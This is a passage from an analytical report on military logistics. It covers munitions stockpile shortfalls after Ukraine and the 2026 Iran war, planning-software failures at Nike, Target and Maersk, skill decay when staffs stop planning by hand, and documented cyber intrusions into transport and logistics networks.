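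By mid-2025 American output of 155mm artillery shells had reached about 40,000 a month, nearly three times the pre-war rate but well short of the 100,000 the Army had wanted by that October. The National Defense University, a Pentagon college, found that production of some munitions rose between 2022 and 2024 while production of others stagnated.

Despite these figures, the American requirement for shells may still have been right for an American war. Ukraine relied on artillery partly because it could not control the air. American forces would use far more bombs, and CSIS counts the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones among the plentiful weapons. But the fighting did undermine the assumptions that a large war would be short and that factories could quickly make up a shortage, and both assumptions could apply to any weapon.

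### The war games on Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War*, by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (January 2023), describes a CSIS war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They ran the game 24 times. Players moved ships, aircraft and troops in turns of about half a week, and rules based on past battles and weapons data decided the results. The designers changed some assumptions between runs, such as how much Japan would take part.

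The United States would probably run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week of war with China, according to CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*. The scarcest in its war games was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which lets bombers attack ships from beyond the reach of most Chinese air defences. The players had about 450 and used them all in the first week of nearly every game.

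That result doesn't depend much on the rules of the game. A B-1 bomber can carry 24 of these missiles, so 19 full loads would use up the stock. The 2026 war with Iran used very few of them, but CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* predicts the stock would shrink quickly in a war with a strong navy.

The effect of running out is less clear. In the games, the United States and its partners usually stopped the invasion despite heavy losses, so a staff that rejected any plan needing more than 450 of these missiles would have wrongly excluded a defence that mostly worked. One reason it worked is that bombers in the main scenario could also use the more plentiful Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM) against ships. Outsiders could not be sure that the JASSM had this ability, so the designers also tried a version of the scenario without it.

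Critics have other reasons to be cautious. Players have little reason to save missiles in a game that ends after a few weeks. The game covered an invasion, which exposes hundreds of ships at once, and a blockade would use up missiles at a different rate. The designers chose which assumptions to vary, so the share of runs that ended in victory is not the probability of winning a real war. CSIS also takes donations from arms manufacturers that would profit from larger orders, which is a reason to check its numbers, as with the bomber arithmetic.

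### The pause in shipments to Ukraine, July 2025

CSIS's *Is the United States Running out of Weapons to Send to Ukraine?* reported that aid to Ukraine was pushing stocks of some weapons down toward the minimum the Pentagon needs for its war plans and training. It called the acceptable level of risk the key judgement.

At the start of July 2025 the Pentagon held back a shipment for Ukraine that reportedly included about 30 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, and about 8,500 artillery shells. The White House said the decision followed a review of military aid to other countries. The Guardian reported that the Pentagon had only about a quarter of the Patriot interceptors its war plans required. That figure came from an internal system that compares stocks with the minimum required.

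The case for caution was serious. In the previous month's war between Israel and Iran, American forces had fired more than 150 Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptors, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, along with an undisclosed number of Patriots. That December, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that stocks of both would stay strategically low until 2030, partly because of transfers to Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

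Others considered the stated shortage a pretext for the pause. NBC News reported that the military's own analysis had found the shipment would not endanger American readiness. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that his staff had seen the numbers and found no shortage that justified the pause. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had long argued for saving weapons for a possible war with China. The quantities were also small. Factories making 40,000 shells a month could replace those in the shipment in less than a week, and the 30 interceptors equaled about seven weeks of average American purchases.

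Trump said on 7 July that he would send more weapons, and some deliveries resumed within days. Stocks could not have recovered in a week, so the threshold had not made the pause unavoidable. It was a reason for officials to pause deliveries, but the president could set it aside once he preferred to accept the risk.

The shell shipment is hard to explain by scarcity, but the Patriot shortage was real. Even so, if the Pentagon had only a quarter of the Patriot interceptors it needed, it would have been far below the minimum whether or not it sent the 30. Comparing the stockpile with that minimum could not show whether those 30 would do more good in Kyiv or in an American depot.

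That spring the Army had also raised its purchasing goal for the newest Patriot interceptor from 3,376 to 13,773. A stock of 2,000 would be 59 per cent of the old goal and 15 per cent of the new one.

### Interceptors in the war with Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimated that the American stock of Patriots had fallen from 2,330 to 1,030 by the time of a ceasefire in April, according to AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026). After more fighting in July, CSIS put the stock of Patriots at 759 to 827 and the stock of THAAD interceptors at 234 to 278, compared with 452 THAAD interceptors before the war (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

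CSIS starts its estimates from the deliveries listed in budget documents, then subtracts the missiles used in combat and 5 per cent for training and testing. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed the estimates, according to Army Times (2026). *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the government's data said the July results were close to the internal figures.

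A week later, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cited sources who said the military had used nearly four-fifths of its THAAD interceptors, which would leave only about 90 if the stock had started at 452. The same sources said it had used about half of its Patriot interceptors, less than CSIS's estimate of two-thirds. These differences matter to a planner because the Army has eight THAAD batteries that hold 48 interceptors each, so 250 would fill five batteries and 90 would not fill two.

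National stockpile totals also overstate what a commander can fire. Warships cannot reload Tomahawk cruise missiles at sea, so a missile in an American depot is of little immediate use. CSIS estimated that the more than 1,000 Tomahawks fired before the ceasefire could have been nearly all of those in the region.

Commanders responded by taking more risk. Winkie and Cohen cite an NBC News report that they were letting Iranian missiles fall on empty parts of bases. They could also fire fewer interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting (an invented figure), firing two at each of 100 missiles uses 200 interceptors and lets about four missiles through, while firing one at each uses 100 and lets about 20 through. Firing one at ten of the missiles and two at the rest saves ten interceptors and lets one or two more missiles through. This fits what Mark Cancian told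 AP, that the risk would rise only a little.

The shortage also came up in Trump's deliberations over Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that the state of the stockpile could affect operations there, a US official told AP. In late July the New York Times reported that Trump had shelved plans to escalate partly because of the shortage, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026). Advisers raised it again before he called off further strikes at the start of August, but a senior official told Cohen and colleagues that Trump had changed his mind after Gulf allies said they feared retaliation. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed.

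The stock figure was therefore one of several influences. Trump also saw both the option and the objection and could weigh them himself, unlike a commander whose staff has dropped a plan without saying so.

CSIS judged that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the danger was a shortage in a later war with China. A Heritage Foundation report, quoted by Defense One (2026), estimated that the Pentagon held less than 10 per cent of the interceptors needed for a long, intense war with China. As in the 300-target example, that percentage depends heavily on how long the war lasts. In *Munition Inventories*, Park (2026) still found a few weapons critically short in November 2026, when Trump was considering resuming the war with Iran.

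### Why the stocks were too small

There are three competing explanations for the munitions shortage. Planners may have assumed wars would be short and set the requirement too low. The services may have known they needed more munitions but spent the money on something else. Or the money may have been available but the factories too slow.

The Pentagon did assume that wars would be short. After the Cold War it planned for two limited regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and bought far fewer munitions. The jump in the Army's Patriot goal suggests that its earlier calculation was much too low for the wars it now expects. Congress has since added a separate line for protracted wars to the annual report.

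But the services also ran short in much smaller wars. The US Air Force ran dangerously low on Hellfire missiles in 2015 while fighting the Islamic State group, according to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. Guided-bomb kits also ran low, so the Pentagon bought more from 2016. They are now plentiful, which suggests that factories could meet a larger order for a simple weapon within a few years.

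Missiles show the same pattern. The table uses estimates from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, AP and Cohen and colleagues.

| Missile | Average bought each year, past decade | Used against Iran by the April ceasefire | Stock back to its pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM | Nearly 500 | About 1,100 | 2027 |
| Patriot | 225 | About 1,300 | Three years or more |
| Tomahawk | 86 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |

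American forces used similar numbers of JASSMs and Tomahawks, and the same shrunken industry makes both. The JASSM stock will recover about three years sooner because the Air Force kept ordering that missile in large numbers. CSIS attributes the low Tomahawk production rate to small past orders. It says the services often cut munitions to pay for something else because a ship or an aircraft serves for 30 years and visibly deters enemies, while a missile sits in a bunker.

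Industrial limits mostly explain why the shortage will last so long. Mergers reduced the number of large aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to 5, and the remaining firms kept little spare capacity because nobody paid them to keep more. Lockheed Martin plans to raise THAAD production from 96 interceptors a year to 400. In November 2026 Trump claimed record munitions production, but Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* pointed out that much of this was capacity still under construction. CSIS describes the immediate problem as time rather than money.

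The evidence therefore favours budget choices as the main cause for Tomahawks, while low requirements probably mattered more for Patriots. The Pentagon classifies its stocks and most of its requirements, so the public can't test this properly, but the armed services committees in Congress can because they receive both numbers every year by law. If stocks were far below the requirement before 2022, budgets were mainly to blame, but if stocks nearly met it, the requirement was too low.

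## What happens when planning software fails, and can staffs still plan by hand?

Armed forces keep most of their inventory figures secret, but companies that misjudge their inventory have to explain the losses to shareholders. These corporate failures are among the best-documented cases of managers relying on planning software that was wrong.

### Three companies with wrong numbers

In 1999 the shoe company Nike began installing software from the supplier i2 to forecast demand and plan production. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which draws on court documents from a shareholder lawsuit, describes two programs that stored data in different formats and could not easily share it. The system dropped some factory orders and duplicated others, so Nike ordered thousands too many of one basketball shoe and thousands too few of another. It also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could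 not look up what they had asked each factory to make.

Early on, a single entry could take a minute to record, and the system often crashed. Nike's vice president Roland Wolfram said the project's small size, with only about 200 users, had lulled the company. The problems became critical in June 2000, and Nike says it had fixed them by November, but its nine-month manufacturing cycle delayed the effect on its accounts. In February 2001 Nike announced that the errors had cut quarterly shoe sales by $80 million to $100 million, and its shares fell 19 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software.

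At the chocolate maker Hershey, the software failed at processing orders. In 1999 the company replaced scores of older systems with a new one that ran everything from stock records to personnel. According to the finance magazine CFO, the project was three months late and Hershey switched on the whole system at once. In mid-September, when shops were stocking up for Halloween, staff were still trying to repair the ordering and shipping functions.

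According to Gross (2010), Hershey could not fill $100 million of orders, and its quarterly profit fell by 19 per cent. The trade magazine Baseline estimates that the company lost about $150 million in sales that year. Hershey refused Baseline's requests for interviews, so there is little public evidence of how long its managers trusted the system, but they knew beforehand that the project was late and the busy season was close.

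Target, an American department store chain, made a larger mistake when it expanded into Canada. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* draws on interviews with nearly 30 anonymous former employees. Staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products into software that was new to the company, with dozens of fields for each product. People straight out of school did much of this work, and nobody told them the entries had to be right. Some typed inches instead of centimetres, or mixed up a product's height and length.

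Target's investigators estimated that the data were right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in its American system. Castaldo doesn't specify whether this means single fields or whole products. If each product has 50 fields and counts as right only when all of them are, staff could get 97.6 per cent of the entries right but only 30 per cent of the products.

In autumn 2012, Target's Canadian managers stopped the merchandising department's other work so that everyone could check every entry with suppliers. A buyer could be responsible for 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each. At five seconds a field, that is between 104 and 167 hours of checking. The check was planned for one week but took two. It removed the worst errors, and experienced employees found it easier because they had kept their own lists of verified data.

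Two senior employees at Target Canada warned in February 2013 that the shops would open with empty shelves, but neither explicitly proposed a delay, and the first shops opened in March. Meanwhile, the warehouses filled with goods that nobody could sell. The forecasting software needed years of sales history that Target didn't have in Canada, so buyers used projections from American headquarters that treated the new shops like established ones. One former employee said the company felt it had to assume sales would be good because it had taken on 124 sites. The German army's leaders had similarly adjusted their forecast to suit the plan in 1941.

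Head office relied on misleading stock figures for more than a year after the opening. Its screens showed products in stock that shop staff could not find, partly because Target judged its young analysts on the percentage of their products that were in stock. Some of them switched off automatic reordering for products that had run out, because the system then stopped reporting those products as missing. If an analyst has 200 products and 60 have run out, 70 per cent are in stock. Switching off reordering for 40 of the missing products raises the reported figure to 90 per cent, and nobody reorders those 40.

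Staff discovered this only after a new president, Mark Schindele, took over in May 2014. He had the function switched back on, and managers saw for the first time how low the stocks were. The company also added a check, already used in its American system, that rejected badly formed entries. By the end of 2014 the shops had the right goods, but too few customers had come back.

Target lost $941 million in its first year in Canada. It filed for bankruptcy protection there in January 2015, after spending $7 billion, and about 17,600 people lost their jobs. The software was only one cause. Fortune (2014) reported that Canadians also thought the prices were too high. Accenture, the consultancy that helped install the main system, said it had done so successfully and had no connection with the problems.

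### The Air Force system that came to almost nothing

The US Air Force lost a similar sum on the Expeditionary Combat Support System, which was cancelled before most units could use it. The system was supposed to combine the work of many older supply and maintenance systems. In October 2010 the programme reported a "critical change", the legal term for a serious overrun or loss of function, according to Aronin, Bailey and colleagues, who studied its costs for the Pentagon. On 14 November 2012 the Air Force recommended cancelling the programme, and the Pentagon did so on 11 December (Bliss, 2013, *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program*).

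By then the Air Force had spent about $1 billion. It estimated that another $1.1 billion would buy only about a quarter of the original capability, and not before 2020.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its inquiry, *The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS)*, in July 2014. It gave three reasons why the system failed: resistance to change inside the Air Force, leaders who did not overcome it, and a failure to deal with risks that officials had identified at the start. A single system works only if bases and depots adopt common procedures, and the Air Force had not gotten them to do so.

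The Air Force's review team was more positive. SupplyChainBrain's *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013) quotes the team's view that much of the work "can be reused", although one senior manager had called the capability delivered "negligible". The failure was expensive but probably prevented few sorties, because squadrons and depots had kept using the old systems. If the Air Force had switched all its systems at once, as Hershey did, it could have lost the use of its supply records as well.

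### Where the comparison with an army holds

Much of what happened at Target could happen in an army. Soldiers already enter unreliable repair times in GCSS-Army, and commanders have the same reasons as Target's analysts to improve a percentage. In a war against a new enemy, planners would also rely on forecasts based on data from elsewhere, as a retailer does when it opens its first shop in a new country.

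An army can take longer than a retailer to find out that it was wrong. Shoppers complained about empty shelves soon after Target's first shops opened, and the annual accounts showed the scale of the loss. An army gets frequent feedback on daily work such as training flights and deliveries to its bases, but it can't see how fast a month of heavy fighting uses up spare parts until it is fighting.

Even in a war, some errors take much longer to notice than others. Suppose a division's fuel use is 20 per cent above the planning factor and typically varies by 25 per cent from day to day. The staff would have good evidence of the error within about a week. Now suppose the planning factor for a certain part is four failures a month, but the part actually fails six times. Chance alone could easily produce two extra failures in a month, so the staff would need about four months of fighting to be equally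 sure. A plan that depended on that part could succeed or fail long before then.

Failure also has different consequences for a company and a military force. Target could close its Canadian stores and keep operating in the United States, but a force that runs out of fuel in enemy territory may not be able to leave.

A military staff could use the remedy Nike adopted after its planning software failed. According to CIO, Nike moved short- and medium-range planning for shoes to a system that relied more on actual orders than on forecasts. Planners checked whether the model's results made sense, and trusted them more for shoes that sold steadily than for new ones. A staff could likewise accept the software's figures for a routine convoy but question them more closely for an opposed river crossing.

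### Ten days without computers

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost almost all its software on 27 June 2017, when a program called NotPetya destroyed its Windows computers around the world. NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and entered Maersk's network from an office in Odessa, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. The next day Maersk could not take new orders, and Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported congestion at some of its 76 port terminals. The attack affected 17 of the terminals, and some had to find extra space for export containers because staff could not look up the bookings.

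Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff worked by hand for ten days, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. The office phones ran over the network and also failed, so staff kept in touch through WhatsApp groups. Technicians quickly set up 2,000 laptops, many from high-street shops, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Without its data, the company did not know what was in its containers. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, adds that staff taped paper documents to containers and took orders through private email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets. One customer booked 500 containers by WhatsApp.

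Snabe said that the volume of cargo fell by only 20 per cent in this period, according to Supply Chain Dive. That figure probably understates how much Maersk needed its software, because ships already at sea kept sailing and customers had booked much of the cargo before the attack. Staff could also fall back on familiar paperwork. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* called the industry's processes "largely manual, paper-based", with up to 30 parties exchanging up to 200 messages about one container. The attack cost the company $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. That is roughly three days' revenue.

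Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. To rebuild its network, the company needed the directory that recorded its users and what each could access. About 150 servers held copies and updated one another, and there was no separate backup. Greenberg reports that the malware wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. The connection was too slow to send the data to England, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to England.

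With the directory back, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to Snabe, who said this would normally take six months. The consultancy Deloitte says more than 130 specialists worked on the recovery in shifts around the clock, though it is describing its own work for a client. Without the Ghana server, Maersk would presumably still have recovered, but its staff would have had to work by hand for longer.

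Maersk's staff still had mobile phones, the public internet and shops that sold laptops. An army cut off from its servers in a war might have none of these, and could have good reason to keep its supply movements off a commercial messaging service. Maersk's staff also knew their business well enough to keep cargo moving without their usual software. Squadrons have done something similar on a smaller scale by tracking F-35 maintenance in their own spreadsheets.

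### Do staff officers still have the skill?

Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue, the Army's deputy chief of staff for logistics, wrote in Army Sustainment's *Army Maintenance Modernization* (2026) that secure communications are "no longer guaranteed". Several of her remedies, such as AI-powered smart glasses and remote advice from experts, work best with a good connection. Others would help a unit that was cut off, such as giving soldiers the technical data, tools and authority to fix their own equipment, and having depot specialists train mechanics by working alongside them.

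Besides these repair skills, a staff needs people who can work out by hand how much fuel 1,000 vehicles will use. The Army has kept some of the means for this, such as a logistics status report in its manual of standard reports that a unit can read out over the radio. But having the format does not show that staffs can use it well. The Center for Army Lessons Learned has warned about staffs that do not know the planning steps, which is a reason for concern, but no public study seems to have scored Army staffs on the same logistics estimate with and without software.

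Studies of other skills suggest how the ability to plan by hand might fade without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments on people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92 per cent of people had done just after training. Skill faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed. Logistics estimates are mental tasks that require accuracy, so the ability to make them by hand may be among the skills that fade more.

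Research on airline pilots suggests the same. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with reduced automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is too small to show how large the loss is among pilots in general.

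*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun routinely using AI to help find adenomas, small growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It counted only examinations that doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

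The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics were also busier in the second period, when they did almost 1,400 colonoscopies in total, and tired doctors might find fewer adenomas.

This may not apply directly to staff officers, because spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual judgement, whereas a logistics estimate is arithmetic that an officer can write down and a colleague can check. The officers may also have less skill to lose. The doctors were experienced before the software arrived, but a captain who has always used a dashboard may never have learned to plan without one, and would then need more than refresher training.

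Hand planning is useful even while the software works. An officer who can estimate a fuel requirement in a few minutes can notice when the software shows twice the correct amount. Target's head office thought its figures looked fine until its staff visited the shops.

### Is planning by hand too slow?

Some planning, such as scheduling a full deployment, is too big to do by hand in time. Units that move often to avoid attack may also change position before a hand calculation is finished. Target had similar trouble with manual work when automatic reordering failed in its first shops. The company switched the system off and had employees check each shelf on foot, which was slow and led to many errors.

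Planning by hand can also remove options because it is slow. Suppose a staff has six good courses of action and 12 hours to test them, and a full test takes 15 minutes with software or four hours by hand. The staff could test all six with software but only three by hand. Dropping the other three untested could do more harm than many of the software's errors.

A quicker calculation lets more plans through the first check, but it can't settle close cases. In the earlier example of a division's advance, 42 tankers carrying 18,000 litres each fell just short of the 800,000 litres needed a day. An officer calculating in a hurry might round to 40 tankers carrying 20,000 litres each, which gives exactly 800,000, so the plan would pass.

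The staff can deal with this by sorting plans into three groups instead of two. If its quick estimates are usually right to within 15 per cent, it can reject plans that appear to have less than about 85 per cent of the fuel they need, accept those with more than about 115 per cent, and tell the commander that the rest are too close to judge from a quick estimate. The advance, with 94.5 per cent of its fuel by exact calculation, would be in that middle group, so the commander would hear about it. If there is time, the staff can do the full four-hour calculation for the plans the commander likes best.

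### What a fallback has to do

A hand estimate needs a starting count, so the staff must keep a recent copy of the records that it can read without the network. How recent the copy must be depends on how fast the counts change. Suppose the fuel battalion's printout lists 50 of its 60 tankers as working. If one in 20 of the working tankers breaks down each day and the mechanics repair three in 20 of the broken ones, the battalion will average 45 working tankers over time.

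| Age of the printout | Best estimate of working tankers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 days | 47.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 days | 46.0 | 3.2 |
| No printout | 45.0 | 3.4 |

A week-old printout is hardly better than the long-run average, which an officer could remember. A daily printout cuts the typical error almost in half. This assumes that breakdowns and repairs continue at their usual rate. If an air strike destroys ten tankers, the printout and the average are both wrong, and the staff needs a report from the battalion.

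Those reports can be short. If six battalions each read out five numbers twice a day, covering items such as working tankers, fuel in stock and ammunition, the headquarters has to write down 60 numbers, which takes ten minutes of radio time at ten seconds each. But if the listener mishears one number in 100, the chance of at least one error in a day is 45 per cent. If the listener reads each number back and this catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Five numbers per battalion can't replace records of every spare part, so a staff working this way could judge whether an advance has enough fuel but not which gearbox to order next.

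The staff also needs its planning factors on paper, along with the terrain and weather they assume, so that an officer can adjust them for mud or cold. When the system comes back, somebody has to enter the handwritten records. If soldiers repaired 20 trucks during the outage and nobody entered the repairs, the system would still list those trucks as broken, and the staff could wrongly rule out a plan as a result.

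To test whether their staffs can do all this, commanders could switch off the staffs' planning software without warning during an exercise. Observers could keep it running out of the staff's sight and save its estimate. They could then compare the staff's estimate and the software's with the fuel and ammunition the units actually used, and count how many courses of action the staff had time to offer.

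## Can an adversary change what the logistics systems report?

An adversary who broke into a logistics system could steal the data, block access to it or alter it, and each would affect a feasibility test differently. A staff that loses its software knows it has to plan by hand, but if the software keeps running and shows false figures, the staff may carry on as usual.

*UltraLog*, a 2005 article on protecting battlefield supply data, makes a similar division. It notes that stolen records could reveal a unit's composition, location and equipment condition to an enemy. Theft can get people killed, but it leaves the owner's copy correct, so the staff's calculations still work. Blocking access to the data, as NotPetya did to Maersk, stops the calculations, but everyone notices and can switch to printouts and radio reports. If the data is altered, the staff keeps calculating with the wrong numbers.

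### Two false entries in a squadron of 24

The squadron in the earlier example had 24 jets, each with a 65 per cent chance of being available. It needed 13 for a mission, and its staff required an 80 per cent chance of having them. Suppose an intruder changes the records so that some jets falsely appear to be in long-term repair. The planner leaves those jets out and applies the usual 65 per cent to the rest.

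| Sound jets falsely listed as in long-term repair | Calculated chance of having 13 | Under the 80 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | Kept |
| 1 | 86% | Kept |
| 2 | 79% | Dropped |
| 3 | 71% | Dropped |

Two false entries are enough to remove the mission. They lower the average number of jets listed as available from 15.6 to 14.3. Ordinary breakdowns typically change the daily number by more than that, so nobody looking at the total would suspect an attack. An enemy could also hide a real shortage, but a false shortage is harder to discover because the operation that would expose it never takes place.

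This kind of attack is harder than it appears from the table, because it works only on plans close to the threshold. If the mission needed ten jets instead of 13, the same two false entries would still leave a calculated chance of 98 per cent. An intruder would need to know which plans are marginal and which rule the staff uses, or change so many entries that someone might notice.

### Break-ins at Transportation Command's contractors

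US Transportation Command relies heavily on private companies. In 2013 airlines provided more than 90 per cent of its capacity to move passengers. Its commander estimated that year that over 90 per cent of deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems. That April the Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how much the command knew about computer break-ins at its contractors.

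The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) counted about 50 successful intrusions or other events in the year from June 2012. The other events included cases in which the FBI thought a company needed a warning but had not confirmed a break-in. At least 20 were successful intrusions by skilled, well-resourced hackers of the kind that usually work for governments, all of which the committee attributed to China. Transportation Command knew of two, although one passage of the report gives the number as one.

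The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions into their networks. Three reported 32 intrusions in total, including 11 attributed to China. The other eight were not aware of any, but the committee cautioned that they might have had break-ins without noticing. The command had heard of one of the 11 intrusions attributed to China. The FBI and defence agencies knew of at least nine more, and the command had heard of one of those.

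Transportation Command's contracts had required companies to report network break-ins since 2010, but by August 2013 the 80 or more companies covered had sent in only two reports. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee interpreted it as the command intended. The clause also applied only to networks that held Pentagon data at the time of the break-in, so it could miss break-ins at airlines that do little military work until a crisis. The FBI and defence agencies often did not realise that a victim worked for the command, which did not give the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014.

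According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the Chinese military stole emails, documents, passwords and computer code from one contractor between 2008 and 2010. In 2010 it stole flight details and passwords from an airline in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lends aircraft to the military in emergencies. In 2012 it got into several systems aboard a ship the command had hired. The committee reported no disrupted shipments or altered records in its seven conclusions. It worried that an attack might follow, because the Pentagon considers the access and skills needed for theft and for an attack to be similar.

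The committee then drafted a law requiring critical contractors to report break-ins by foreign governments. General Paul Selva, the command's leader, said the command would make reporting a contractual duty, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Contracts already contained such a clause, so the improvement depended on companies understanding the new one. Selva and his successor, General Darren McDew, told the committee in July 2015 that the command's cyber defences had improved, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015), though this was the command's own assessment.

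### Russian spying on aid to Ukraine

In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries issued a joint warning about a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025) describes a campaign of more than two years against dozens of government bodies and companies that work in air, sea and rail transport. The targets were in 13 countries, including Ukraine, Poland, Germany and the United States.

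The intruders looked for accounts with details of aid shipments to Ukraine, such as the sender and recipient, the train, ship or aircraft, the route, the container numbers and the contents. The agencies think the unit probably also used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track supplies. In a sample of more than 10,000 internet-connected cameras that the unit targeted, 81 per cent of the attempts were against cameras in Ukraine, and most of the rest were against cameras in neighbouring countries.

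The intruders stole information about shipment routes and contents that could help Russia choose what to attack. The agencies describe the campaign as espionage, and their account mentions no shipment that the intruders stopped or manifest that they changed. The agencies reported that the unit had also scouted a manufacturer of components for railway control systems, which might suggest an interest in disruption, but they did not confirm a break-in there.

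### Chinese access to transport networks and ports

In February 2024, CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, and other American and allied agencies warned in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Some were on American territory outside the mainland, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

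The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. They inferred this from its choice of targets and its behaviour, as it took login details but did little else once inside. In one case it had reached a control system. The agencies had confirmed the access but reported no disrupted transport or altered logistics data. The Transportation Security Administration's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) warns that such attacks would "impede military readiness". But CISA named sectors rather than companies, so the public cannot tell how many of the victims carry military cargo.

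In September 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported finding cellular modems with no clear purpose on port cranes made by the Chinese company ZPMC, which by some reports supplied about 80 per cent of America's quay cranes. The modems could in principle allow remote access. ABI Research's *Spying from a Crane?* adds that the US Coast Guard found no malicious software and that ZPMC dismissed the investigation as paranoia. This evidence does not show that anyone used the modems to steal, disrupt or alter anything.

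American intelligence agencies expect "significant but recoverable" disruptions if the United States intervenes in a war over Taiwan, according to their annual threat assessment as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). Chinese cyberattacks on transport are among the causes. Recovery may still come too late for a particular plan. The airlift in the earlier example took 16 days and had a deadline of 20, so five days without flights would make it late even if everything worked again afterwards.

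### Has anyone altered military logistics data?

There appears to be no public case of an outside attacker altering a military force's logistics data. The best-documented false entries came from insiders, such as the Marines in the MV-22 squadron.

Officials have expected such an attack for more than a decade. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, said to expect data corruption in a war with an equal power, and warned that commanders might quickly lose trust in their information. James Clapper, then head of American intelligence, predicted in 2015 that manipulating data would probably be the next step in cyber warfare, according to Dark Reading's *Data Manipulation*. *Securing the Army's Weapon Systems and Supply Chain against Cyber Attack* (2017), from AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, describes hypothetical attacks in which diagnostic tools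 give false readings and cargo goes onto the wrong ships. Breaking Defense described a hypothetical case in which a supplier with a scrambled stock database sends a destroyer the wrong parts. It also reported that Pentagon wargames had shown that an attack on contractors could defeat a mission even if the military's own networks were secure. None of these warnings and scenarios describes an attack that took place.

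The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Suppose intruders had altered contractors' records five times, and Transportation Command had the same two-in-20 chance of hearing about each as it had with break-ins in 2012 and 2013. The chance that it would have heard of none is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. Reporting rules have become stricter since then, so that chance is probably lower now. But a government that discovered an alteration might keep it secret.

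Alteration is probably rare in peacetime, because an intruder who changes a record risks discovery and the loss of access, and a false shortage is most useful when a commander is about to choose a plan. Volt Typhoon may have stayed inactive for so long because it was saving its access for a war, or because it could do little more than get in. Access alone does not show whether an intruder could alter the right record without anyone noticing.

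### What the tests have covered

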